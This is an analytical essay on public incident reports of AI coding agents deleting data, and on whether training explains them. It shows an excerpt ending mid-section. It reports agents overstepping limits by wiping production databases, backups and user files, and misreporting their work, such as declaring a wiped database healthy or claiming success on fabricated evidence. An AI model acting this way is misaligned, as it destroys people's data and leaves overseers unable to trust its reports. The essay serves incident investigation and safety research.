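# What public reports of AI agents destroying data can and cannot show about training as the cause

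## How an agent comes to delete data, and what it means to blame training

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and query databases with limited human input. Software developers use agents to write and repair code, and often to manage the machines and databases the code runs on. Since 2025, users have published many accounts of agents taking destructive actions, which are actions that delete or overwrite data or systems the user wanted to keep.

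*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of incidents and exploits in which agents harmed or exposed files. Overwriting and other writes made up 44% of the operations, deletion 39%, and leaks of passwords and other secrets the rest. The deletions included entire drives, home directories (the folders that hold users' personal files) and documents in cloud storage. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Because these figures cover only reported cases, they don't measure how often agents do such things across all their use.

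Training is only one of several things that affect whether an agent deletes a user's data. Many readers take reports of such deletions as evidence that training makes agents careless, but judging that inference requires knowing what happens between a user's request and a lost file.

### From request to harm

Suppose that a developer asks an agent to test a change to a program. The request does not mention deleting anything.

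A harness, the software around the model, puts the developer's request into a longer prompt, runs the model's commands and applies the permission rules. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of cheating by coding models, describes a fairly simple harness. A system prompt opens every run, assigns the model the role of a coding agent and encourages it to reason step by step and use its tools. The harness also attaches a reminder with that run's settings to the user's message. When the model writes a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model for the next step. After an hour of this, the developer's sentence may be a small fraction of the text on which the next command depends. Much of the rest is file listings, error messages and command output that the developer may never have looked at.

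The model then chooses a command, often after writing a reasoning trace, the text in which it works out what to do. In this example, the program under test stores its settings in the home directory. To protect the real settings, the agent changes HOME, the variable that holds the directory's location, to point to a temporary folder. After the tests run, the agent cleans up with a command that deletes everything under HOME. If HOME has reverted to its original value by then, perhaps because the harness started a new shell (the program that interprets commands), the command deletes the developer's own files.

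The example is invented, but agents have deleted real home directories. In July 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explained a handful of reports of unexpected deletions by the model GPT-5.6 in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog. Most commonly, Sottiaux wrote, the model had tried to override the HOME variable to define a temporary directory and had then deleted the real home directory by "honest mistake". He did not explain in the statement how the mistake arose, so the fresh shell is only one possible cause. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists a similar case from 10 July 2026. A sub-agent, which a main agent starts for part of a task, reportedly misread the variable and began deleting the home directory of a user, Matt Shumer, who stopped it partway.

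Before a command runs, the harness checks it against the permission settings, which are the rules and credentials that determine what the agent can do and which actions need approval. For Codex, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that typically confines the agent to the current workspace, and an approval policy that determines when the agent must stop and ask. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs commands or modifies files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these prompts, and a single option turns them all off. Checks like these could have caught the deletion in the example, but in the pattern Sottiaux described, users had enabled full access and were running Codex without its sandbox or its automatic review of actions.

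Once a command is allowed to run, the operating system carries it out as though the user had typed it. The usual Unix command for deleting a folder and its contents, when run with the option that forces deletion, deletes without confirmation and doesn't move anything to a recycle bin. How much the user loses depends on what was deleted and whether a copy survives. If a copy of the project exists elsewhere, the deletion is a nuisance. If the command deletes a production database whose only backups could be deleted with the same credential, the data may be gone for good. In a disposable copy of a computer, the same command does no lasting harm, which matters because agents do much of their learning in such copies.

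### Reinforcement learning and the training hypothesis

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a vast body of writing. Developers then train it further. For agents, much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which describes the infrastructure at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, divides the process into three stages. During the rollout, the model works on a task in a sandbox, reading files and running commands. The training software then computes a reward from signals such as the share of tests that pass. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the kinds of action that scored well become more likely. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) gives a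 compatible account of an earlier coding model, GPT-5-Codex, which was trained with reinforcement learning on real-world coding tasks, partly so that it would run tests repeatedly until they passed.

The sandboxes are disposable, and one production unit of DeepSeek's platform serves about 3 million of them a day. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, treats disposable sandboxes as non-negotiable for agents that can take real actions on websites, because a learning agent explores, "including the actions you didn't anticipate", and with access to a live delete button it could repeat an irreversible action ten thousand times in a night. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of training environments, makes a similar case for simulation in general, where an otherwise catastrophic failure only requires a harmless reset.

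The suspicion about training also starts with this precaution. A training habit is a tendency, instilled by training, to act in a certain way across many situations. The training hypothesis is the claim that such a habit made a destructive action more likely. The usual version is that agents practise in disposable copies of computers, earn reward for finishing tasks and lose nothing by deleting things, so they may learn not to check first. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) explicitly describes the risk that agents trained in simulation learn that aggressive trial and error is the best policy where it has no consequences, then carry it over to production systems, where errors are irreversible.

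Whether careless deletion lowers an agent's reward in training depends on what it deletes. Suppose an agent attempts the same task twice, earning 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. In one attempt it lists a folder's contents before deleting the folder, and in the other it deletes the folder straight away. If the tests pass both times, both attempts earn 1, and the weight update does not favour the careful one. If the task also limits the number of steps, listing the contents uses one, so over many attempts the hasty approach may earn slightly more. But if the folder held a file that the tests needed, the hasty attempt earns 0, and training makes that behaviour less likely. Reinforcement learning therefore does discourage some careless deletion. The hypothesis concerns deletions that do not affect the reward. In a sandbox, these include deletions of nearly anything outside the task, because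 the sandbox does not hold anyone's personal files or a colleague's database.

Developers can extend the reward to cover more of a model's behaviour. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes rewarding a model for leaving a simulated user's edits in place. Experiments on related kinds of misconduct have had mixed results. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) found that rewarding task success alone can strengthen a small model's tendency to violate stated limits. But in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), standard reinforcement learning on coding tasks mostly did not increase cheating on tests.

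In a trivial sense, training is behind every command an agent issues, because training produced the weights. To be interesting, the hypothesis must claim that a model without the trained habit would have deleted the data less often, given the same prompt, files and permissions. Commentators sometimes blame training with less evidence than this comparison requires. Writing about a different incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Willison (2026) suspected that reinforcement learning was the key to what went wrong, while admitting to "little knowledge" of how the method works in practice. OpenAI's timeline of that incident at least mentioned a training run, whereas a user who finds an empty home directory has no such information about the model's training.

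### Rival explanations

An agent may delete data because its instruction was ambiguous. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its internal log of agent misbehaviour, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. OpenAI gives "clean the folder" as an instruction that can mask a dangerous command.

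A fault in the harness could also be the cause. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* retells an October 2025 report in which Claude Code ran a recursive delete from the root of the file system, even though the developer, Mike Wolak, had not turned off permission prompts. Docker sells tools for isolating software, so it has an interest in such stories. If the account is right, the permission check may have failed or an overly broad approval rule may have let the command through, but neither would explain why the model wrote the command.

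Excessive permissions increase the damage an error can do, whatever caused it. They are also hard to avoid entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that ordinary work takes agents outside the project folder, because programs read the user's configuration files and package managers write to shared directories.

An agent's environment can also mislead it. Anthropic's examples of honest errors include mistaking a shared resource for a test resource. A live database with "test" in its name might well fool a human engineer. An attacker can also mislead the agent by planting instructions in a file or web page that it reads (prompt injection).

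Finally, the agent may have made a mistake because its ability is limited. DeepSeek's engineers saw many such mistakes during training and evaluation. One agent searched every file from the root directory down, read a special system file and triggered a bug that crashed the operating system's kernel. Another was supposed to send attack commands to a separate target machine but ran them inside its own container. Huang and colleagues attribute such failures to ordinary commands and execution errors, not to deliberate attempts at damage.

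An outside observer cannot easily tell an agent's mistakes from its habits. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, found that agents tend to act before reading the parts of a project that their task depends on, and that on file-management tasks they modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases. This could reflect a lack of skill, but it could equally be a learned preference for getting on with the job in models that are able to look first. Anthropic calls something close to the latter "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent understands the user's goal but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. Its examples include deleting remote branches. But the label only describes what the agent did, so it would fit whether the behaviour came from reinforcement learning, the system prompt or the wording of the request.

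### Where training sits among the causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a framework that sorts these explanations into three kinds of cause. They borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where analysts trace a crash from the pilot's error back to the conditions and the organisation that made the error likely.

System factors are properties of the agent that stay the same across uses: its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which here means most of what the harness does. Contextual factors are the task definition, tools and information available on a particular occasion. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, though the term does not imply a human-like mind. These errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but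 on this account they arise from system and contextual factors.

Two of the four system factors therefore concern training, and system factors are the causes furthest removed from the lost files. In the home-directory example, the cognitive error is that the agent did not understand what HOME referred to at the moment of deletion. Its full access is a contextual factor. A harness that silently discards the variable's temporary value would be a system factor, and so would a habit of deleting without looking, but only the habit would support the training hypothesis. Establishing the error and the permissions is therefore not enough to show that training was a cause.

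The categories overlap in places. Ezell and colleagues note that a reward function is part of the system but encodes a goal that comes from the task. They also caution that the science of how training leads to particular behaviour is at an early stage, citing an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Even with full access to its model and records, OpenAI wrote only that its training changes "may have played a part". Investigators can use the framework to form hypotheses about causes, but to test them they need activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools, most of which public incident databases lack.

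### Three questions that reports run together

A typical account of a deletion mixes up what happened, what made it possible and what made the agent inclined to do it, although each needs different evidence.

Ordinary records are the best evidence of what happened, meaning which commands ran and what they did to files. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* notes that traditional security logs mostly provide this information, recording that a process started or a file changed, but leave defenders to work out why. Retellings can distort even these basic facts. Sottiaux wrote that the GPT-5.6 deletions "most commonly" occurred under certain conditions, but Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changed this to "almost always". It also changed the deletion of a directory to the clearing of a variable, which on its own would remove no files.

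The question of what made the deletion possible concerns permissions, the harness and the state of the backups. Excessive permissions or a failed approval check can be part of the answer, but neither strictly competes with the training hypothesis, because a careless model and weak safeguards can both contribute to the same accident. A successful fix at this level also doesn't show why the agent acted. Anthropic lists overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model (one pursuing a goal of its own) as reasons for dangerous actions, and says the defence in all four cases is to block the action.

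The training hypothesis and the remaining explanations compete to explain inclination, meaning why the model produced this command in this situation. Sottiaux's statement that the deletion was an honest mistake answers only a small part of that question. It does not explain why GPT-5.6 was redefining HOME, or why it deleted a directory without first confirming the location. Practice in containers where the home directory holds nothing of value could have encouraged both behaviours. So could the many human-written scripts that do the same thing, which a model would have seen while learning to predict text, before any reinforcement learning.

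## What the best-known incident reports contain and leave out

Seven of the best-known reports of agents deleting data appeared between July 2025 and November 2026. They vary widely in detail. One user posted what he described as his full session with the agent. At the other extreme, a newspaper's sources blamed an agent for the loss of a television season, and the broadcaster replied that the cause was "not AI". Much of the press coverage summarizes what the affected people wrote, so their own accounts matter more than how many articles repeat them.

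### Seven reported deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. By 18 July the agent had deleted the app's database, although he said he had told it not to change any code without permission. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reconstructs the events from his posts. The agent told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible, but on 19 July Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. The earliest explanation in the coverage came from the agent, which admitted "a catastrophic error of judgement". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident "unacceptable" in a reply quoted by The Stack, a technology news site. He said the company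 had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically.

Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* reports that Anuraag Gupta, a product manager experimenting with AI coding, gave Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, a simple request to move some files. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent's command to create a folder failed, but the agent carried on as though the folder existed, and the moves that followed overwrote every file but one. Some Windows move commands treat a destination that doesn't exist as a new file name. Each file would then take the same name and replace the one before it, which would explain why only one was left. An attempt to undo the damage failed. Gupta published a post-mortem on 25 July 2025. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) reported that it traced the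 loss to the agent's misreading of the failed command. According to the Ukrainian site dev.ua, Gupta also blamed the lack of a verification step. The site cites researchers who attributed the case to hallucination, the tendency of models to generate plausible but false information. Gupta attached to his report a file he called the "full powershell conversation", a reference to the Windows command-line program PowerShell.

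On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the course database of DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. The press reported it in March. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his newsletter alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a list of what it manages in a state file. That file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as absent and began to build duplicates. Grigorev stopped the run and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive that contained the old state file. The agent unpacked it, which put the course platform back on Terraform's list, and then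 ran the command that destroys everything on the list. The platform lost its network, its database with two and a half years of coursework, and the automated snapshots of that database. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev blamed himself: "This incident was my fault". In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he had been running the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts.

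Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* as lifeof_jer in April 2026, a day after the deletion it describes. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It deleted the production database and all the backups of the storage volume in nine seconds, with a single request to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. Crane highlighted the agent's written "confession", but he blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors". HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes him as saying that two safeguards had failed at once: the rules in Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's own project rules. Both are text that the model reads, so they may make a deletion less likely but can't block one as a permission setting can. Since the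 request succeeded, the credential it used must have allowed deleting both the database and its backups.

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project on Windows in 103 seconds. The post was gone by 25 September, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, so readers now depend on the press for its details. The agent was helping to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The most detailed account of the mechanism is a Russian report, Antipov's (2026) *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The developer asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. An existing script could not do this in place, so the agent wrote a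 new one to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, and the script followed them into the live project. Its log listed 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The developer attributes the rest to the live project. The script also damaged the project's local version history, which SC Media UK describes as unrecoverable, and the developer admitted having no current copy in a remote repository. The causal analysis is the developer's own, and Antipov wrote that not even the scale of the loss had been independently confirmed.

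In the Swedish case, it is disputed whether an agent was involved. The newspaper Aftonbladet reported in October 2026 that the production company Mastiff had lost the finished season of a reality show, "The Challenge Sverige", after giving an AI agent access to its server. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) attributes this account to the newspaper's sources, who said the files could not be recovered. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it had not heard whether an agent was at fault. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, later blamed the "human factor" and denied that an AI agent had "acted independently". As Landymore points out, this doesn't rule out AI involvement. Both accounts would be consistent with an employee giving an agent a bad instruction. Lindqvist said the big problem was a backup that didn't work.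 The raw footage survived, so Mastiff could cut the season again, and TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to the following year.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages in his course documents. He came back from lunch to a message in which Claude admitted deleting files. It had deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. The first explanation came from Claude, which blamed its "own carelessness" in the message. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reported on 6 November 2026 that Baude had recovered everything through Dropbox and had told the story as a public service announcement. Baude published the exchange on X, according to the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва, in *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго*. A published chat can show what a user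 asked for and what the agent wrote afterwards, but it may not include the commands that ran in between.

### What is on record

The table shows how much of the evidence these accounts make public, with "Unknown" for anything they do not show. An exact model version means the particular set of weights that served the session, so a name such as Claude Opus 4.6 does not count as one.

| Case | Full session log | Exact model version | Permission settings | Original instruction | Prior state of the system | Cause checked by someone other than the reporter |
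|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr | No, only posts and screenshots | Two model names only | Unknown | No exact prompts | Unknown | Unknown; Replit acknowledged the incident |
| Gemini CLI | Yes, according to Gupta | Unknown | Unknown | Paraphrase, unless the log has the wording | Partial: a folder was missing | Unknown |
| DataTalks.Club | Short quotations only | Unknown | Partial: permission prompts were off | Paraphrase | Yes, in Grigorev's description | Partial: AWS confirmed the deletion request |
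| PocketOS | Unknown | Model name only | Partial: written rules | Unknown | Partial: backups were within reach of the same request | Unknown |
| 48,000 files | Unknown; counts from the script's log | Unknown | Unknown | Paraphrase | Partial: 614 junctions, no current remote copy | Unknown; scale unconfirmed on 26 September |
| Swedish television season | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partial: the backup did not work | Disputed by TV4 |
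| Baude's lecture notes | Partial: a published chat | Unknown | Unknown | Paraphrase, unless the chat has the wording | Unknown | Unknown |

No row in the table is complete, and none fully identifies the model version. The Stack names two models behind Replit's agent, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but doesn't specify which one produced the command. Only Gupta's case has a log that its owner presents as complete, and the AI Incident Database calls that log "purported".

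Outside confirmation is almost as scarce. AWS support told Grigorev that the request it received had clearly asked to delete everything, including the snapshots. Masad's apology confirms that something went wrong at Replit. Neither statement explains why a model chose the command. Coverage of another report from October 2026, about a deleted C: drive (normally a Windows computer's main drive), said that the cause was not established. Most stories about the other seven could accurately have said the same, at least about the agent's inclination.

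The omission of a user's instructions from a report matters most when the user says the agent ignored a prohibition. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nobody is supposed to change the software. He later concluded that apps like Replit can't enforce one, so his freeze was a request to the model, not a permission setting. If the agent could see the request and deleted the database anyway, that would suggest it disregarded instructions, which is a different fault from failing to check. But The Stack notes that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't tell how he worded the freeze or how long before the deletion he last mentioned it. The Register quotes him as saying "I explicitly told it eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this", but "this" may not refer to the deletion, because the remark follows a list of other errors, including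 a database of 4,000 fictional people.

Grigorev gives far more context than anyone else, but the agent's wording at the decisive moment is still uncertain. In his alexeyondata post, the agent has been deleting the duplicates individually when it writes, "I cannot do it. I will do a terraform destroy." This suggests that some commands were failing and the agent looked for another method. In the interview with Rootly, he says it complained that "it's boring to delete these one by one". Taken literally, that suggests a preference for shortcuts, which fits the training hypothesis much better. Grigorev was probably paraphrasing for effect in the interview, but a reader who saw only that version could draw strong conclusions from it.

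The two accounts also differ on what Grigorev had asked for. In the interview alone, he recalls telling the agent that this was production, which it must not touch, and that it should show him a list before deleting anything. By that account, the agent broke an explicit instruction. But in both accounts he saw the agent propose the destroy command, thought the idea made sense and let it go ahead. Rootly's summary accordingly says he approved the command.

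Condensed retellings can attribute an incident to a different cause. Fortune (2026) gives the root cause of the DataTalks.Club deletion as "a small setup mistake on a new laptop". The missing state file explains the duplicates but does not by itself explain the loss of the course platform. Terraform's destroy command removes what the current state file lists, and the platform was not listed until the agent unpacked the archive. Fortune's sentence leaves out that step, the only one the agent took without Grigorev noticing. The Tom's Hardware headline instead overstates the agent's role by calling Claude "rogue", which suggests defiance, although the same headline describes the deletion as accidental.

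In three of the cases, as in the home directory deletions that Sottiaux described, the agent seems to have been wrong about what a name referred to. Gupta's agent moved files into a folder that did not exist. The Windows script treated links to the live project as part of an old copy, and the Terraform command acted on a state file whose contents had changed. Listing the folder, testing for junctions or reading Terraform's plan before approving it would probably have exposed the error in each case. A trained habit of acting without checking would therefore fit all three.

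Limited ability would also explain these failures, as would an environment that misleads people too. Grigorev teaches Terraform, and he did not notice the swapped state file either. Gupta's complaint about the missing verification step comes closest to describing a habit, but it concerns a single session. A harness could also have supplied that step by stopping the agent when a command failed.

Several of the people affected put much of the blame on the setup. Crane blames his vendors, and Lindqvist complains about the backup. The developer who lost 48,000 files admitted having no current remote copy, and other Reddit users criticized the developer harshly for it. Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox runs on Windows only with an added Linux layer called WSL2, so that developer may also have had fewer protections available than a Mac or Linux user.

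Grigorev goes furthest, saying outright that Claude is not to blame. He faults himself for relying too heavily on the agent, never fully testing his backups and making the database too easy to delete. That is a judgement about responsibility, but he also told Rootly that if he had done the work by hand, he would not have unpacked the production state into the working folder and then run destroy. If he is right, the agent helped cause the loss. However, he is comparing Claude with an experienced engineer who knew what was in the archive, not with a model that lacks the supposed habit. The agent was also not careless throughout. In both accounts, it had advised him to keep the new project's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, and he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

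## What a session log would settle, and what it would leave open

A session log is the ordered record of prompts, model outputs, commands and tool results from one period of work. It would show which of Grigorev's two versions of what his agent wrote is right. Most coding agents save a log automatically, so much of the evidence missing from public reports probably existed for a while on the user's computer.

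### What a screenshot leaves out

Claude Code writes each session to a text file, one entry per line. According to a developer's notes, *Claude Code Transcript Format*, every entry includes a timestamp, the working folder, the software version and a link to the preceding message. Command results have their own entries, with a field that flags errors. Anthropic says that anything that passes through a tool goes into the file, including the contents of files the agent read. The log can also hold the system prompt and instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, where users write standing rules for a project. Google's *Session management* gives a similar list for Gemini CLI and adds summaries of the model's reasoning, when available.

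A screenshot of the last few messages omits nearly all of this. In Gupta's case, the trouble began when the agent carried on after a command to create a folder failed. Someone who saw only the end of that session would learn that files were missing, but not whether an earlier tool result had shown the failure.

The user's instructions are also likely to be off the screen, and the model may no longer have had them. When a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. Suppose a user writes "don't touch the production database" at the start of a long session and the summary leaves it out. If the model then deletes the database, the user will think it disobeyed, when the fault lies in the summary. Claude Code's log marks where a compacted segment begins, so an investigator can check whether the prohibition is still in the summary. A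 comparable log from Replit would show whether Lemkin's code freeze was still in the prompt when the agent deleted his database.

Finally, the log records what the agent wrote about a command before running it. The agent can't have written this to excuse the outcome, because it did not yet know the outcome. The statement may still misrepresent why the model chose the command.

Even a complete log omits some information. OpenAI's *示例配置*, a sample configuration for Codex, includes a limit on how much of each tool's output the software stores, so a long file listing may be cut short. The log also doesn't include a copy of the disk. Claude Code keeps checkpoints, which are saved states of the files it edits, but according to *Anatomy of a Claude Code session*, these don't cover files that shell commands change or delete. A log can therefore prove that an agent deleted a folder without showing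 what was in it.

### Where the logs are, and how long they last

Claude Code stores its logs in the `.claude` folder in the user's home directory. By default it deletes them after 30 days, but users can shorten that to one day or turn logging off. Recent versions keep sessions run through Anthropic's desktop app regardless of age. Gemini CLI stores its sessions in `.gemini`, also in the home directory, and has the same 30-day default. Codex files its logs by date under `.codex`, according to *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle* (2026), and has had a command for archiving old ones since version 0.136. It also offers what OpenAI calls an ephemeral session, which runs without a user present and saves nothing when it finishes.

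Cursor, the tool in the PocketOS case, also keeps its transcripts on the user's machine. According to a reply in *Chat history gone after PC restart*, a thread on Cursor's forum, there is no server copy, and several users have lost their history after a reboot.

These logs are stored in the user's home directory. A command that wipes that directory, as in the deletions that Sottiaux described, also wipes the log of the session that issued it, unless the user stops it in time or has a backup. The most destructive cases may therefore leave less evidence than others.

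The 30-day limit matters because questions about training tend to come up later, after other users report similar incidents. Under the current default, the log of the DataTalks.Club deletion of 26 February would have disappeared by the end of March unless Grigorev copied it. Users who still have a log also have a good reason not to publish it, since Anthropic warns that the files are unencrypted and include any password a command prints.

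### The Wisp database wipe

In July 2026 Wisp, which sells blogging software, published *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, an investigation into the loss of its own production database. The article is partly an advertisement, but it gives the exact command and timestamps, which most of the reports in the previous section lack.

The first sign of the loss was a returning user who received a new account. The database's user table held three rows, all created after the loss. Statistics kept by Postgres, the database system, showed almost no deleted rows but marked the tables as newly created, which meant that something had removed whole tables and rebuilt them empty. Only the tables managed by Prisma, a tool for changing the structure of databases, were affected, while another set of tables survived with months of data. Wisp's automated deployment scripts used only two safe Prisma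 commands, so the investigators suspected a command from a developer's computer.

The investigators found a leftover settings file with owner-level credentials for production in the folder where Claude Code had been working. They searched nearly 2,000 session logs for destructive Prisma commands, and one log matched. In that session, the agent had run `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma uses a shadow database, a scratch copy that it wipes and rebuilds. The agent gave the production database's address both as the database to compare and as the shadow database, so Prisma wiped the production database.

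The log records the command at 14:32:39 UTC. Seconds before running it, the agent had written, "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Afterwards it reported that production was "completely healthy". The first new account appeared in the empty database 72 seconds after the command.

Claude Code's logs are ordinary text files that their owner can edit, so Wisp is wrong to call the transcript "immutable". The case is still convincing because the database's records independently point to the same kind of command at the same time. The search terms that Wisp printed do not match `migrate diff`, so if Wisp printed them accurately, the file must also contain another phrase on the list, such as `migrate reset`. The agent may only have read or mentioned that command, but it could have run it. The full log would show whether it did, but Wisp published only excerpts.

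If the excerpts are representative, they rule out several explanations. The agent planned no changes, so it was not carrying out an ambiguous request to tidy something up. The case also does not look like deliberate deletion or defiance of a rule. The destructive arguments are in the command the model wrote, so the harness did not garble a harmless command.

The agent also doesn't seem to have mistaken production for a test database. A second post, Wisp's *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database*, argues that the agent "had no way to know" that the difference between staging (a rehearsal copy of a system) and production mattered. But the variable it passed to Prisma was called PROD, and its closing message was about "Prod". Its error was apparently about what the command would do to the database.

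The log would leave open why the model was wrong. The model may not have known how Prisma treats a shadow database. The tool's design could also have misled it, as it could mislead a person, because "diff" sounds harmless. Prisma says that it wipes the shadow database at the start of every run "with no prompt", and that its documentation can only warn against using the same address for the shadow database and the main one. The credentials allowed the mistake to reach production but don't explain why the model made it.

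The training hypothesis also remains possible. An agent that has practised on disposable databases can reuse a convenient address there without consequence, and may not learn to look up an unfamiliar option first. The agent's report that production was healthy would fit the same habit if it had not checked whether the tables still held data. Wisp does not quote the output the agent saw after the command. If that output showed only the tables' structure, it might have looked normal, because Prisma had just rebuilt them.

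Wisp's second post is confusing on this point. Wisp writes that the agent "wasn't being careless", and then that confidence built on staging "silently carries a destructive habit to production". An agent's weights do not normally change as a customer uses it, so success on staging would not normally train a habit into the model, although the second quotation may sound like the training hypothesis. Wisp's developers could instead have become more confident after that success, or the agent could have read notes left from staging.

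The same mistake has happened at least twice. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, an entry dated 28 July 2026, describes a Claude Opus 5 agent that ran the same Prisma command, with the production address in the same wrong place, while repairing the database of a developer's personal project. According to the entry, Prisma dropped all 22 tables, although the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The repetition makes a one-off accident less likely and points to something the two sessions shared. But both sessions involved a confusing tool and a model from Anthropic, so the repetition doesn't favour training over Prisma's design as the cause.

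### How far back the log must reach

In the Wisp case, the mistake was the destructive command itself, but often the mistake comes earlier. Grigorev's agent unpacked an archive that changed what the later command would destroy, and the agent in the home-directory example redefined HOME before it began to clean up.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, measured this delay in recorded agent runs. The runs combined seven models with three harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that runs command-line tasks in containers and uses tests to score the final result. After discarding incomplete runs and unevenly covered tasks, the researchers had 1,794 runs, of which 1,184 had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed each run and decided the final labels.

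For each failure, the annotators marked the decisive error (the one that determined the failure), the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign that something was wrong. The median decisive error came at step 7, where a step is one round of reasoning and action. The point of no recovery came around step 12 and the first visible sign around step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so half of the decisive errors happened within roughly the first quarter of a typical run.

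An agent's mistake can go unnoticed for many steps. In one run, GPT-5 tried at step 2 to move into a project's repository. The command had no effect and printed nothing, so the agent assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong folder. At step 23, it tried to save the work to the repository, and an error message showed that it wasn't in one. A screenshot of that message alone would suggest a problem with saving, although the mistake happened 21 steps earlier. If the last step had been to clear the current folder, the agent would have emptied the wrong one, and its final command might have looked reasonable.

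An investigator who has only the last ten steps may therefore blame the wrong action. No fixed number of steps is safe to keep, because some errors lie much further back than the median, and the instructions that define an error are often at the beginning. Zhao and colleagues tested the value of those instructions by having another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the opening parts of 600 runs and judge whether each was already past recovery. Given only the task's name, it caught 3% of the failures in which the agent had ignored a stated requirement. Given the task's main requirements as well, it caught 22%. That is still poor, but the improvement suggests that a reader loses a lot when a report omits the original request.

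A final message reporting success is weak evidence that nothing went wrong earlier in the session. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence, and this typically began just as the run became unrecoverable.

The annotators also classified the cause of each decisive error. The most common was acting on an unverified assumption (30.7%), followed by a lack of knowledge about the subject or tool (24.0%). The researchers classed 57.9% of the errors as epistemic, meaning that the agent had the necessary information available but ignored, forgot or misread it. This is the study's closest category to carelessness, and it was more common than a lack of competence. The two can be hard to tell apart. In the Wisp case, the agent made an unverified assumption about the shadow database because it seems not to have known how one works.

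The epistemic errors don't by themselves support the training hypothesis. They accounted for 57% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures in one harness and 80% in another, so the software around the model seems to have affected how often any tendency from training led to failure. The figures also may not apply directly to deletions, because the tasks came from a benchmark, the models date from 2025, and few of the failures would have caused data loss. The order of events probably generalizes better than the step counts.

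### The limits of 20,574 real sessions

Logs from ordinary work avoid the first of those problems. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Most were chat histories that users had exported with a tool called SpecStory and put in public repositories. The other 5,785 came from developers who had agreed to public logging of their command-line agents between January and April 2026.

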